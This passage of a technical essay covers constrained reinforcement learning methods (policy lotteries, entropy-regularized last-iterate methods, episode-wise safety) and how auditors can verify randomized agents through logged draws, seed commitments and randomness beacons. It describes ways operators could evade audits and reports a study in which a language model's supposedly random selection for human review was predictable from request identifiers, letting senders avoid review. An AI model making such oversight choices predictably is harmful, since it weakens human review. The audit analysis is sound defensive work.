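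*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach to any convex set of acceptable averages. Its algorithm, APPROPO, combines a standard reinforcement learner with a "no-regret" update rule, one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. With gradient descent as the update rule, the distance to the acceptable set shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. More rounds do not remove a further error term, which depends on how far the learner's policies are from true best responses.

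Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, apply the primal-dual method to recorded data, so the agent doesn't have to try out policies while learning. Fitted Q iteration finds the best response by estimating the value of each action from the data, and fitted Q evaluation estimates the resulting policy's cost. After learning, the agent draws one policy from all the rounds and follows it.

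Their rule for when to stop also provides the guarantee. We can state it for a single budget, with a reward in place of their main cost. Let R̂ be the lottery's expected reward, E the amount by which its expected cost exceeds the budget (or 0 if it doesn't), and B the highest price allowed. Two numbers bracket the best achievable reward R*:

- The upper number is the highest value of "reward minus average price times excess cost" that any policy can reach. The optimal policy has no excess cost, so this number is at least R*.
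- The lower number is R̂ − B × E, the lottery's reward after it pays the highest price for its excess.

The algorithm stops when the two differ by at most ω. Then R* − R̂ + B × E ≤ ω, so the lottery's reward is at most ω below the best possible, and the excess E is at most (ω + R̂ − R*) / B, which is small when B is large. Le and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to B²/ω².

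With real data the two numbers are estimates, so the full theorem adds error terms that shrink as the dataset grows, and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Its stated bound on the excess is weaker than the one above because the numerator also grows with B. However high the designer sets B, the bound never falls below twice the largest one-step cost.

In the first experiment, an agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid of ice with holes in it. The algorithm learned from 5,000 recorded runs and had to keep the probability of falling into a hole at or below 0.1, about 75% of the rate in the data. The returned policy always met this limit and did as well on the main objective as an agent trained online without any limit. The limit therefore doesn't seem to have reduced performance here, so the task hardly tests the need for randomization.

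In the second, more demanding experiment, a simulated racing car had to drive fast using raw images as input while limiting its braking and its distance from the center of the lane. Each limit was 75% of the level an unconstrained agent reached, and the data came from about 1,500 runs. The lottery over policies broke the braking limit in several early rounds but then met both limits, with a main score close to the unconstrained agent's. Le and colleagues also tried a grid of fixed penalty weights, but only about 10% of the resulting policies met both limits.

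A user who wants a single policy can pick the best one from the lottery, according to the estimates. This was reasonable for the racing car, because the individual policies almost always satisfied the limits. In the two-junction task, the user would be left with only slow-slow, which earns nothing.

### Averaging the policies themselves

A lottery averages the expected rewards and costs of its policies, but a single policy made by averaging their action probabilities generally does not, as we saw in the example with two routes. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) explain in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* that the lottery over the rounds' policies converges to an optimal lottery, but that the averaged policy is not guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy, because expected cost is not linear in the action probabilities.

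Kitamura and colleagues conclude that this invalidates the results of Miryoosefi and colleagues and of Le and colleagues. For Le's main algorithm, the objection misses its target. That algorithm draws one policy and executes it, so its expected cost really is the average. (Kitamura and colleagues have since withdrawn their own paper's main theorem because of an unrelated error, which does not affect the point about averaging.)

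The objection does apply to a variant in the appendix of Le's paper. The variant represents each policy by the weights of a linear value estimate, averages the weights, and returns the policy that takes the best action under the averaged estimate. It records the new policy's cost as the average of the earlier policies' costs.

At each of the two junctions, going fast is worth 1 − λ more than going slow when the multiplier is λ. The repeating multipliers 0.90, 1.35, 1.20 and 1.05 average 1.125, so under the averaged estimate going fast is worth 0.125 less than going slow, and the new policy goes slow at both junctions. The algorithm would record an expected cost of 0.5 for this policy, but its true cost and reward are both 0.

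Averaging the parameters of a neural network can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a network with one parameter θ sets the probability of going fast at each junction to 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). With θ = 10 the policy nearly always goes fast, and with θ = −10 it nearly always goes slow. The table compares four ways of combining these two policies with weights of 1/4 and 3/4.

| What the designer averages | Chance of "fast" at each junction | Expected cost |
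|---|---|---|
| Nothing; draw one policy per episode | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Action probabilities | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| The network's parameter θ | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Value estimates, then take the best action | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the action probabilities works here only because the vehicle reaches both junctions under every policy.

### Storing the lottery, or distilling it

A lottery over all the rounds requires storing the policy from each one. For a network with a billion parameters at two bytes each, a thousand rounds take up two terabytes. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) raise two practical objections to these lotteries, that they require this storage and that the drawn policy might violate the constraint badly.

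A designer can reduce storage by pruning the lottery. If the algorithm has estimated the reward and cost of each stored policy, a small linear program can choose new weights and drop all but a few policies. For the vehicle, pruning keeps one copy each of fast-fast and slow-slow with weights of exactly 1/4 and 3/4, which also removes the excess left over from the early rounds. But errors in the estimates can make the new weights wrong, and the algorithm must still store the candidates until training ends.

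The alternative is to distill the lottery into one network:

1. Run the lottery for many episodes, with a new draw each time.
2. Record every state and the action taken there, but not which policy was in use.
3. Train one network to assign high probability to the recorded actions.

Let n(s, a) be the number of records for state s that contain action a. Training usually maximizes Σ n(s, a) log π(a | s). The best π(a | s) is then the share of the records for state s that contain a. This is the earlier conversion formula with counts in place of the occupancy measure.

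In the two-route example, the network therefore learns to go fast at x with probability 0.9, as in the exact conversion. If the designer collected the same number of examples from each policy at x, the network would learn a probability of 0.5. In a discounted task, each record from step t also needs a weight of γᵗ.

The network must produce a probability for each action. If it predicts a single average action instead, combining a policy that steers left around an obstacle with one that steers right can produce a policy that steers straight into it.

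Small errors in the copy can add up. Suppose an episode has H steps with costs between 0 and 1, and at each step the network picks a different action than the exact conversion would with probability at most ε, averaged over the states the lottery visits. The chance of any difference during the episode is then at most Hε. One difference can change the total cost by up to H, so the expected cost can be off by as much as H²ε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10. This is a worst case, but it is a reason to measure the cost again after distilling.

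Distillation changes what happens in individual episodes even when the copy is perfect. Distilling the all-or-none lottery makes the vehicle draw separately at each of the two junctions, unless the network also receives the cost so far as an input.

### Methods whose last policy is good enough

Many practitioners deploy the policy from the final round instead of drawing one at random. With the basic primal-dual method, the vehicle's final policy is either fast-fast or slow-slow, depending on when training stops. Smaller policy updates don't necessarily help. NPG-PD, a widely studied method, moves the policy gradually, but Lu and colleagues show its policies oscillating on a problem with one state and two actions. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) surveys these methods and classes NPG-PD's guarantee as "average-iterate",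 which means it covers the average over the rounds and not the final policy, as a "last-iterate" guarantee would.

The usual way to obtain a last-iterate guarantee is to reward the agent slightly for acting randomly. The algorithm adds τ times the entropy of the action probabilities, a measure that is highest when all actions are equally likely. Each price then has exactly one best response, which changes smoothly with the price. For the vehicle, the best response is to go fast at each junction with probability

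1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − λ)/τ))

With τ = 0.1, this equals 1/4 at a Lagrange multiplier of about 1.11. Repeating the earlier run with the same starting multiplier and step size gives successive policies with expected costs of 2.00, 1.99, 1.47, 0.26, 0.47 and 0.50, and the multiplier settles. The final policy randomizes separately at each junction and meets the budget without a lottery.

The entropy bonus can pull the policy away from the true optimum, as Kitamura and colleagues (2024) object. In the variant where going fast at the second junction earns only 0.8, the best policy goes fast half of the time at the first junction and never at the second, for a reward of 0.5. With τ = 0.1, the vehicle goes fast with probability 0.41 at the first junction and 0.09 at the second, and earns 0.48. A smaller τ reduces this loss but makes the best response jump more sharply, so the Lagrange multiplier has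 to move in smaller steps. For the original task, learning is stable near the solution only if the step size η is below about 5.3τ.

This trade-off is one reason last-iterate guarantees have tended to require many steps. Lu and colleagues count how many policy-gradient evaluations (calculations of how to improve the current policy) each method needs to reduce both the reward loss and the constraint violation to order ε. By their count, an earlier method for finite horizons needs on the order of 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the error could take about a thousand times as many evaluations.

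One algorithm combines the entropy bonus with a small pull toward zero on the Lagrange multiplier, the weight given to the constraint. After each change in the multiplier, it improves the previous policy by K steps instead of searching for a best response from scratch. The multiplier changes slowly, so the previous policy is already close to the new target. If the initial policy is accurate enough, the number of evaluations needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε to the power 2 + 3/2ᴷ, apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent is 3.5 for K = 1, so halving the error takes about eleven times as many evaluations. It falls to 2.75 for K = 2 and approaches 2 as K increases.

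The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with some slack. Unlike many earlier proofs, it does not assume that the episode might start in any state. On the two-action problem where NPG-PD oscillated, the measured constraint violation and loss of reward of the new algorithm's policies both went to zero. The theorem still allows a violation of order ε, so a designer who cannot accept any violation can train against a slightly stricter budget.

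### Violations that cannot cancel

A good final policy says nothing about how much damage the agent did while learning. If the agent deploys policy k in training episode k, there are two common ways to add up the violations:

- Cancelling: Σₖ (Cₖ − b)
- Non-cancelling, or "hard": Σₖ max(Cₖ − b, 0)

Cₖ is the expected cost of policy k. In the cancelling sum, a low-cost episode offsets a high-cost one. Suppose the vehicle deploys each policy from the basic primal-dual run.

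| Episodes | Cancelling sum | Non-cancelling sum |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | 3 | 40.5 |
| 1,002 | 3 | 378 |

The vehicle has almost stopped violating its budget by the first measure, but by the second it is still adding violations at the same rate, because it drives fast-fast in a quarter of episodes. With the entropy bonus, the non-cancelling sum levels off at about 4, and nearly all of that comes from the first three episodes.

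Some algorithms aim to keep the non-cancelling sum at zero from the start, so every deployed policy must meet the budget in expectation. StepMix and EpsMix guarantee this in each episode for small problems. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) achieve the same guarantee for problems with very many states in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs with Linear Function Approximation*. "Linear function approximation" means that d known features describe each state-action pair, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. The amount of computation then depends on d, not on the number of states.

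They write the constraint as a minimum b on the expected total of a "utility", which works like a budget with the sign reversed. The agent must already know a safe policy that clears this minimum by a margin ξ. Before each episode, their algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, does the following:

1. It uses the data so far to compute optimistic estimates of reward and cautious estimates of utility.
2. It considers a family of policies that randomize at every state, with a number λ that sets how much weight they give to utility. This λ plays the role of the price.
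3. If the policy for λ = 0 passes the cautious test, it deploys that policy. If even the largest allowed λ fails, it deploys the safe policy.
4. Otherwise it repeatedly halves the range of λ to find a small value that passes, and deploys the corresponding policy.

The basic primal-dual method increases the Lagrange multiplier only after a violation, and then only by a small step. OPSE-LCMDP finds a multiplier large enough to satisfy the constraint before the agent acts.

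With high probability, every deployed policy meets the constraint, and the total loss of reward grows in proportion to √K over K episodes. The number of episodes that use the safe policy grows only logarithmically with K and in proportion to 1/ξ², where ξ is the margin by which the safe policy meets the constraint. Learning is therefore slow when this margin is small.

The proof uses a mixture that the algorithm never computes. The mixture is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of the safe policy and the optimal policy, and the proof relies on the fact that some single policy has this average as its occupancy measure. The safe policy satisfies the constraint with a margin, which offsets the uncertainty about the optimal policy. As the data accumulate, the mixture can give the optimal policy more weight and still pass the cautious test, so caution reduces performance less.

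Kitamura and colleagues tested OPSE-LCMDP on small random problems with 5 states, a media-streaming task, and random problems with 100 states and 5 features, averaging the results over 10 random seeds. Its measured non-cancelling violation was zero throughout, while that of an earlier algorithm for linear problems kept growing. OPSE-LCMDP stopped using the safe policy after roughly 10,000 episodes. A third algorithm, DOPE, also had no violations in the two smaller tasks, but it solves a linear program that would need at least 10¹⁰ matrix entries for the problems with 100 states. The experiments support the theorem only loosely, because Kitamura and colleagues adjusted the sizes of the optimistic and cautious corrections by hand for each task instead of using the values from the proof.

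Zero violation here means that the expected totals meet the constraints. In the streaming task, a base station chooses between a fast and a slow service at each of four steps, and must choose the slow one at least 2.4 times per episode on average. Every episode has a whole number of slow steps, so a policy that averages exactly 2.4 must have some episodes with two or fewer, and these do not count as violations.

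## What an auditor can check

An auditor can't tell from one episode's total whether an agent meets its budget on average, but can check whether the agent followed the random procedure its operator declared and whether anyone tampered with the draws. No published work seems to compare how well the two forms of randomization can be audited, so the comparison has to be inferred from research on agent logs, public lotteries and verifiable random numbers.

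### What each form leaves on record

An operator using an ex ante lottery declares a list of deterministic policies with their probabilities and logs one draw per episode. If the policy instead randomizes at every state, the operator declares one table of action probabilities and logs one random number per decision. In both cases, the log must also record the states and actions, plus the controller's memory state if it has one.

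| | Ex ante lottery | Per-state randomized policy |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | policies and weights | one table of action probabilities |
| Random numbers in the log | one per episode | one per decision |
| For 1,000 episodes of 100 decisions | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| What fits the declaration if the log omits the draws | any pattern that a listed policy produces | any action in the support |

Storage is not a serious obstacle to logging the random draws, since 100,000 random numbers fit into less than a megabyte. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study software agents that call tools and query databases. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that the log omits, an auditor cannot decide whether the agent complied, however many other events the log contains. The rule "take the action that the draw selects" depends on the draw, so an auditor cannot check compliance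 with it unless the log includes the draw.

Logs often leave out the random draw. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* lists their usual contents as inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, including those that help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. This requirement applies from December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 for those in Annex I. The article does not mention random draws or seeds, even in its list of minimum contents for remote biometric identification. But if an agent meets its budget only on average, nobody can trace why it took a costly action without knowing the draw, which is a good reason to count draws among the relevant events.

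### Replaying an episode

The auditor replays an episode by feeding the logged states into the declared policy and comparing its actions with the logged ones. Suppose the operator of the two-junction vehicle declares the all-or-none lottery, and the log lists slow-slow as the drawn policy. If the vehicle went fast at the second junction, that one action proves that it deviated from the policy.

Suppose the operator declares separate draws, with a 1/4 chance of going fast at each junction, and logs no random numbers. Every possible run is then consistent with the declared policy. Under that policy, a vehicle has about a one in a trillion chance of going fast at both junctions in ten episodes in a row. Such a record would be overwhelming evidence of a deviation, but the auditor couldn't point to a single wrong action. To prove a deviation, the auditor would need to find an action that has zero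 probability under the declared policy.

Logging the random numbers removes this difference. If the declared rule is "go fast when the number is below 0.25", a single log entry showing that the vehicle went fast on a 0.62 proves that it broke the rule.

Even if the draw wasn't logged, a lottery over fewer policies is easier to check. The all-or-none lottery never produces the pattern fast-slow, so that pattern proves a deviation whichever policy the vehicle drew. A lottery that gives some weight to all four policies allows every pattern, so no pattern by itself proves a deviation.

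Replay can confirm that the actions match the log, but the log itself may be false. An operator who wants fast-fast can choose it and record it as the result of a draw, or write a number below 0.25 next to every fast passage. Nian and colleagues grade logs by how well they resist tampering. In the better ones, each entry includes a hash of the previous entry (a short fingerprint that changes if the data change), and the strongest also carry digital signatures. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. These protections can reveal changes made to an entry after it was written, but not whether the entry was false from the start.

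### Fixing the random numbers in advance

The remedy is to fix the random numbers before the episode. Computers usually generate them from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. Suppose the seed for one episode produces 0.62 and then 0.11. If the vehicle goes fast whenever the number is below 0.25, it will go slow at the first junction and fast at the second. Anyone who knows the seed can work this out before the vehicle leaves.

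In effect, the seed selects the deterministic policy slow-fast from the product lottery. A per-state policy with a fixed seed is therefore an ex ante lottery, and the operator needs to log only one seed per episode. For an auditor, much of the difference between the two forms depends on what the operator fixes and records beforehand.

If the agent can return to a state, the generator must use the step number as well as the state. Otherwise the agent will repeat its first action in that state on every visit, which changes its expected counts, as in the wait-or-leave problem. Replay would not reveal the mistake, because the agent would be following the declared generator exactly.

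The operator also needs to fix the seed without revealing it, which a cryptographic commitment makes possible. The operator publishes a string of characters that reveals nothing about the seed, and later discloses the seed so that an auditor can check it against the string. Substituting another seed after publication is practically impossible. But the operator can still try many seeds beforehand and commit to a convenient one, so part of the seed should come from a source the operator doesn't control.

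Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes a scheme for choosing which airport travelers to search. Each morning, the security agency commits to a secret number and then rolls dice in public. The sum of the two numbers is the day's key, and a published function of the key and a traveler's name determines whether the agency searches that person. Travelers can't predict the result because they don't know the secret number. The agency can't steer the result because it committed to its number before rolling the dice. At the end of the day, the agency opens the commitment to reveal the secret number, so anyone can check the searches.

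A randomness beacon can replace the dice. It is a public service that publishes fresh random values at set times. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, from the US standards institute, gives a general procedure:

1. Publish a statement S that specifies every step of the operation and names a future beacon value.
2. When that value R appears, compute the seed as Hash(S‖R), the hash of S and R joined together.
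3. Carry out the operation with that seed.

For the vehicle, S would contain either the action probabilities or the list of policies, along with the random number generator and the episode number. NIST notes a "randomness/determinism duality", meaning that the public can check a random procedure only if everything in it apart from the random value is deterministic.

The check also depends on trusting the beacon. In *Randomness beacons in theory and practice*, Bonneau (2025) describes the goal as a source that attackers can't manipulate, predict or block. In NIST's reference design, each release contains 512 new random bits and a signature, links to earlier releases by hashes, and commits to the bits in the next one. An operator who doesn't want to rely on the beacon alone can include in S a commitment to a secret value, then combine that value with the beacon's output in the seed. Then even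 someone running the beacon dishonestly couldn't predict the result.

### When replay is inexact

The proof by a single mismatch assumes that the auditor can reproduce the policy exactly. This is easy for a table of actions but not for a large neural network, because different chips and software add up the same numbers in different orders and round them differently. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which a language model produced 80 different outputs when it answered the same prompt 1,000 times, even though it always chose its top-scoring next token (a piece of text). A deterministic policy inside such a network could fail an exact replay without any wrongdoing.

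Karvonen and colleagues check models that choose tokens at random. The sampler adds noise generated from a seed to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same model and seed can repeat the calculation and get the same token more than 98% of the time. When the tokens differ, the verifier measures how far the provider's token falls below the highest total and averages this gap over many tokens. For two of the three models tested, a few hundred tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed or a heavily compressed copy of the model.

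The paper also tests a simpler check that doesn't use the seed and measures the average probability of the tokens under the declared model. A provider can defeat it by running a compressed model and adjusting the amount of randomness until the average matches. When this was done, the simpler check performed close to chance, while the check with the seed still worked, because far fewer outputs match a particular seed than have the right average. The method needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

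### Testing whether the odds are right

Without a seed, an auditor has to test the odds statistically. Suppose the operator declares a 0.25 chance of going fast, and the auditor wants to notice if it is really 0.35. A common standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the higher rate. The usual approximation for the number of independent draws is

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

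where p₀ is the declared probability and p₁ is the alternative. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Here the formula gives

n = [(1.96 × 0.433 + 0.84 × 0.477) / 0.1]² ≈ 156

or roughly 160 draws. Among 160 draws, the auditor expects 40 fast ones if the declaration is true and 56 if the real probability is 0.35. A count of 51 or more, or of 29 or fewer, would raise the alarm.

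Smaller differences take many more draws to detect. Telling 0.25 from 0.30 takes about 610 draws, nearly four times as many, and telling 1% from 2% takes about 980.

The two forms collect these draws at different speeds.

| Way of acting | Draws per episode | Episodes for 160 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante lottery | 1 | 160 |
| Separate draws at both junctions | 2 | 80 |
| Fresh draws on 100 visits to a state | 100 | 2 |
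| Fresh draws at a state that half of episodes reach | 0.5 on average | about 320 |

An auditor needs 160 episodes to check the lottery, however long the episodes are. Checking per-state draws takes 160 visits, which may take two episodes or several hundred. The figure of 80 episodes for the two junctions assumes that the auditor pools them. If the actual probabilities were 0.35 at one junction and 0.15 at the other, the pooled rate would still be the correct 0.25.

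A lottery between two policies has only one weight to test, but a per-state policy can have many separate probabilities. If an auditor tests 20 states at the 5% level, an honest agent will fail at least one test in 64% of audits. Lowering the level to 0.25% per state reduces this to about 5%, but the auditor then needs about 290 draws from each state.

Counting visits is a valid test only if the draws are independent. Suppose the agent uses an always-or-never lottery that draws "always" with the declared probability of 0.25. Over two episodes of 100 visits each, it takes the action 0, 100 or 200 times. An agent that draws separately at each visit would take it about 50 times, give or take 12, so the test always raises an alarm even though the lottery uses the declared odds. The auditor can identify the cause by looking within episodes. At the two junctions, separate draws produce one fast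 and one slow passage in 3/8 of episodes, while the lottery never does. Under separate draws, the probability of seven episodes in a row without such a mix is less than 4%.

An agent can also have the right rate without randomizing. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked AI models to send about 1% of customer requests, chosen at random, to human review. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol picked 9 of 1,008, or 0.89%, which would pass a test of the rate. But the model based its choices on the long identifier attached to each request. It picked five of the six requests whose identifiers, read as numbers, fell in the lowest 1% of the range, four of the 13 whose last few digits fell in the lowest 1% of theirs, and none of the other 989, so a sender who could choose the identifier could avoid review.

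Ezaki and colleagues suggest testing for this by repeating the same input and checking whether the choice repeats more often than it would with independent draws. An auditor can test a per-state policy this way by putting the agent in the same state many times. The paper also reports that when each request came with a random number, four models followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases, although only six of the numbers required review. An operator whose agent is a language model should therefore generate and log the draws in ordinary code.

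### Before the agent is in use

Nian and colleagues observe that an inspection before deployment can cover an agent's code and settings but not what it later does. In such an inspection, an auditor who has a list of the lottery's policies and their weights can examine each policy separately. In the lottery that splitting produced for the two-route task, "route a, slow" has a weight of 1/18, so 90 ordinary test runs would include it only about five times. An auditor with the list can run that policy 90 times, then combine its results with those of the other policies using the lottery's weights.

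The list also shows which policies exceed the budget. Anyone reading the all-or-none lottery can see that it includes fast-fast, which has a cost of 2, and can object before the vehicle leaves. Under separate draws, the same run has a probability of 1/16, but the table of action probabilities has no entry for it.

A per-state policy leaves the auditor only one policy to evaluate, and an auditor who knows the transition probabilities can compute its exact expected cost from the balance equations. Checking rules about combinations of actions is harder. Suppose a rule forbids going fast at x after taking route b. Policies A and B both obey it, but the per-state policy converted from their lottery breaks it in 4.5% of runs. An auditor who relies on test runs needs about 65 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a violation. For rarer combinations, the number of runs needed is about three divided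 by the combination's probability.

An auditor who knows which transitions are possible can treat every action in the support as available and search for a path that breaks the rule, without waiting for a violation to occur by chance. If the state includes the relevant part of the past, here the route, the search covers every combination without listing the deterministic policies. With 20 decision points and two actions at each, there are over a million policies but only 40 actions to consider, plus whatever the record of the past adds.

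A list of policies helps an auditor only if it is short. If a primal-dual algorithm returns a thousand networks, the auditor must test a thousand policies, which is another reason to prune the lottery first.

### A lottery the public can watch

Organizers of citizens' assemblies face a similar problem. They choose a panel at random from a pool of volunteers, but it must meet quotas for age, gender and other characteristics, so they draw a whole panel at once. A panel corresponds to a deterministic policy, and a volunteer's chance of selection corresponds to an entry in the occupancy measure.

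In *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) want observers to understand each person's chance of selection and to verify the draw without reasoning in depth about probability. Under their method, organizers publish 1,000 numbered panels and draw the three digits of the winning number from lottery machines. Organizers in Michigan used a lottery of this kind in 2020. For the vehicle, the published list would have 250 lines for fast-fast and 750 for slow-slow.

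Most weights are not exact multiples of 1/1,000. The wait-or-leave lottery gives "always wait" a weight of 1/11, which rounds to 91 lines. If waiting used more of the budget than leaving and the budget were tight, the operator should round down to 90. Rounding needs more care for panels because it affects every volunteer's chance at once, but in 11 real selections Flanigan and colleagues found lists that kept the original chances almost exactly.

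The method doesn't suit a product lottery over a million policies. The operator could draw 1,000 policies from it, publish them and then draw one, which gives each policy the same overall probability as before. But once the list is published, the expected cost is the average over the policies on it. If the operator samples the 1,000 policies from the vehicle's separate draws, that average will typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.02 and will exceed the budget about half of the time.

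### Redrawing until the result suits

An operator who profits from fast runs may draw a policy several times and keep the one with the highest reward. Every draw is genuine, so an auditor finds nothing wrong on replay. The table gives the vehicle's expected cost if the operator draws several policies and keeps the one with the highest cost for the whole episode.

| Number of draws | All-or-none lottery | At-most-one lottery | Separate draws from one seed |
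|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.89 | 1.00 | 1.47 |

The at-most-one lottery limits the damage from dishonest draws because no policy on its list has a cost above 1. A designer who suspects such draws can therefore partly protect the budget by choosing suitable policies. Per-state draws without a seed give no such protection. If the operator can redraw up to three times at each junction, the expected cost is 1.16, the same as for the all-or-none lottery.

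Tying each episode to one beacon value in advance prevents redrawing, but the operator could still, for example, cancel an episode after an unwelcome draw and blame a technical fault. The log must therefore include canceled episodes, and the operator should explain in the published statement what happens after a cancellation. NIST warns that such failures are hard to foresee.

An operator who already knows the draws for the next ten trips can also manipulate the order of the episodes, assigning the fast-fast draws to the most profitable trips or to those without an inspector. The blog Educated Guesswork recommends publishing the list of candidates in a fixed order, the random number generator, and the method for computing a seed that nobody can yet predict. It suggests taking the seed from an outside source such as lottery results or the last digits of stock prices, as an internet standards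 body does to choose a committee. For the vehicle, the operator would publish the order of the trips before the seed is available.

Reordering the draws doesn't change how often each policy is used, so a test of those frequencies can't detect it. A test of whether the draws are correlated with something they should be independent of might. *Remote Auditing (2025)* checks field experiments by testing whether satellite images taken beforehand predict who received the treatment, which they shouldn't if the assignment was random. An auditor could similarly test whether an inspector's presence predicts which policy is drawn. The paper notes that such a test detects only deviations correlated with the data it uses, and that passing it does not certify that the assignment was random.

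### Knowing the rest of the episode

Someone who knows the drawn policy knows how the agent will respond in every state until the episode ends. Sometimes they can infer the policy from the first action. The next table gives the chance that the vehicle goes fast at the second junction, for an observer who saw what it did at the first.

| At the first junction | All-or-none lottery | At-most-one lottery | Separate draws |
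|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| slow | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

With separate draws, the first action gives no information about the second. This matters if someone, such as a thief waiting for a slow vehicle, could exploit that information. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) make a related point about citizens' assemblies, where an unpredictable panel is harder to bribe. They note that many lotteries over panels give every volunteer the same chance of selection, but that a lottery over only a few panels can make one person's selection depend strongly on another's. Their algorithms choose the lottery with the highest entropy, meaning the least predictable.

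A lottery over a list of policies short enough to read cannot have high entropy. As de Azevedo and Gölz point out, a draw from m published policies has an entropy of at most log m. For 1,000 policies, the limit is about 10 bits, the entropy of ten fair coin tosses. If an agent instead takes a risk with probability 0.1 on each of 100 visits, its choices have an entropy of about 47 bits. A published lottery would need more than 100 trillion policies to be as unpredictable.

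A per-state policy loses this advantage if its seed leaks, because anyone who has the seed can predict every later action. The operator should keep the seed secret until the episode is over, as the airport in Boing Boing's example does with its daily key. The operator itself can still use the seed to predict actions during the episode. If that is a concern, the agent can use a new beacon value for each decision. Nobody can then predict its next action, but the agent has to wait for the beacon each time.
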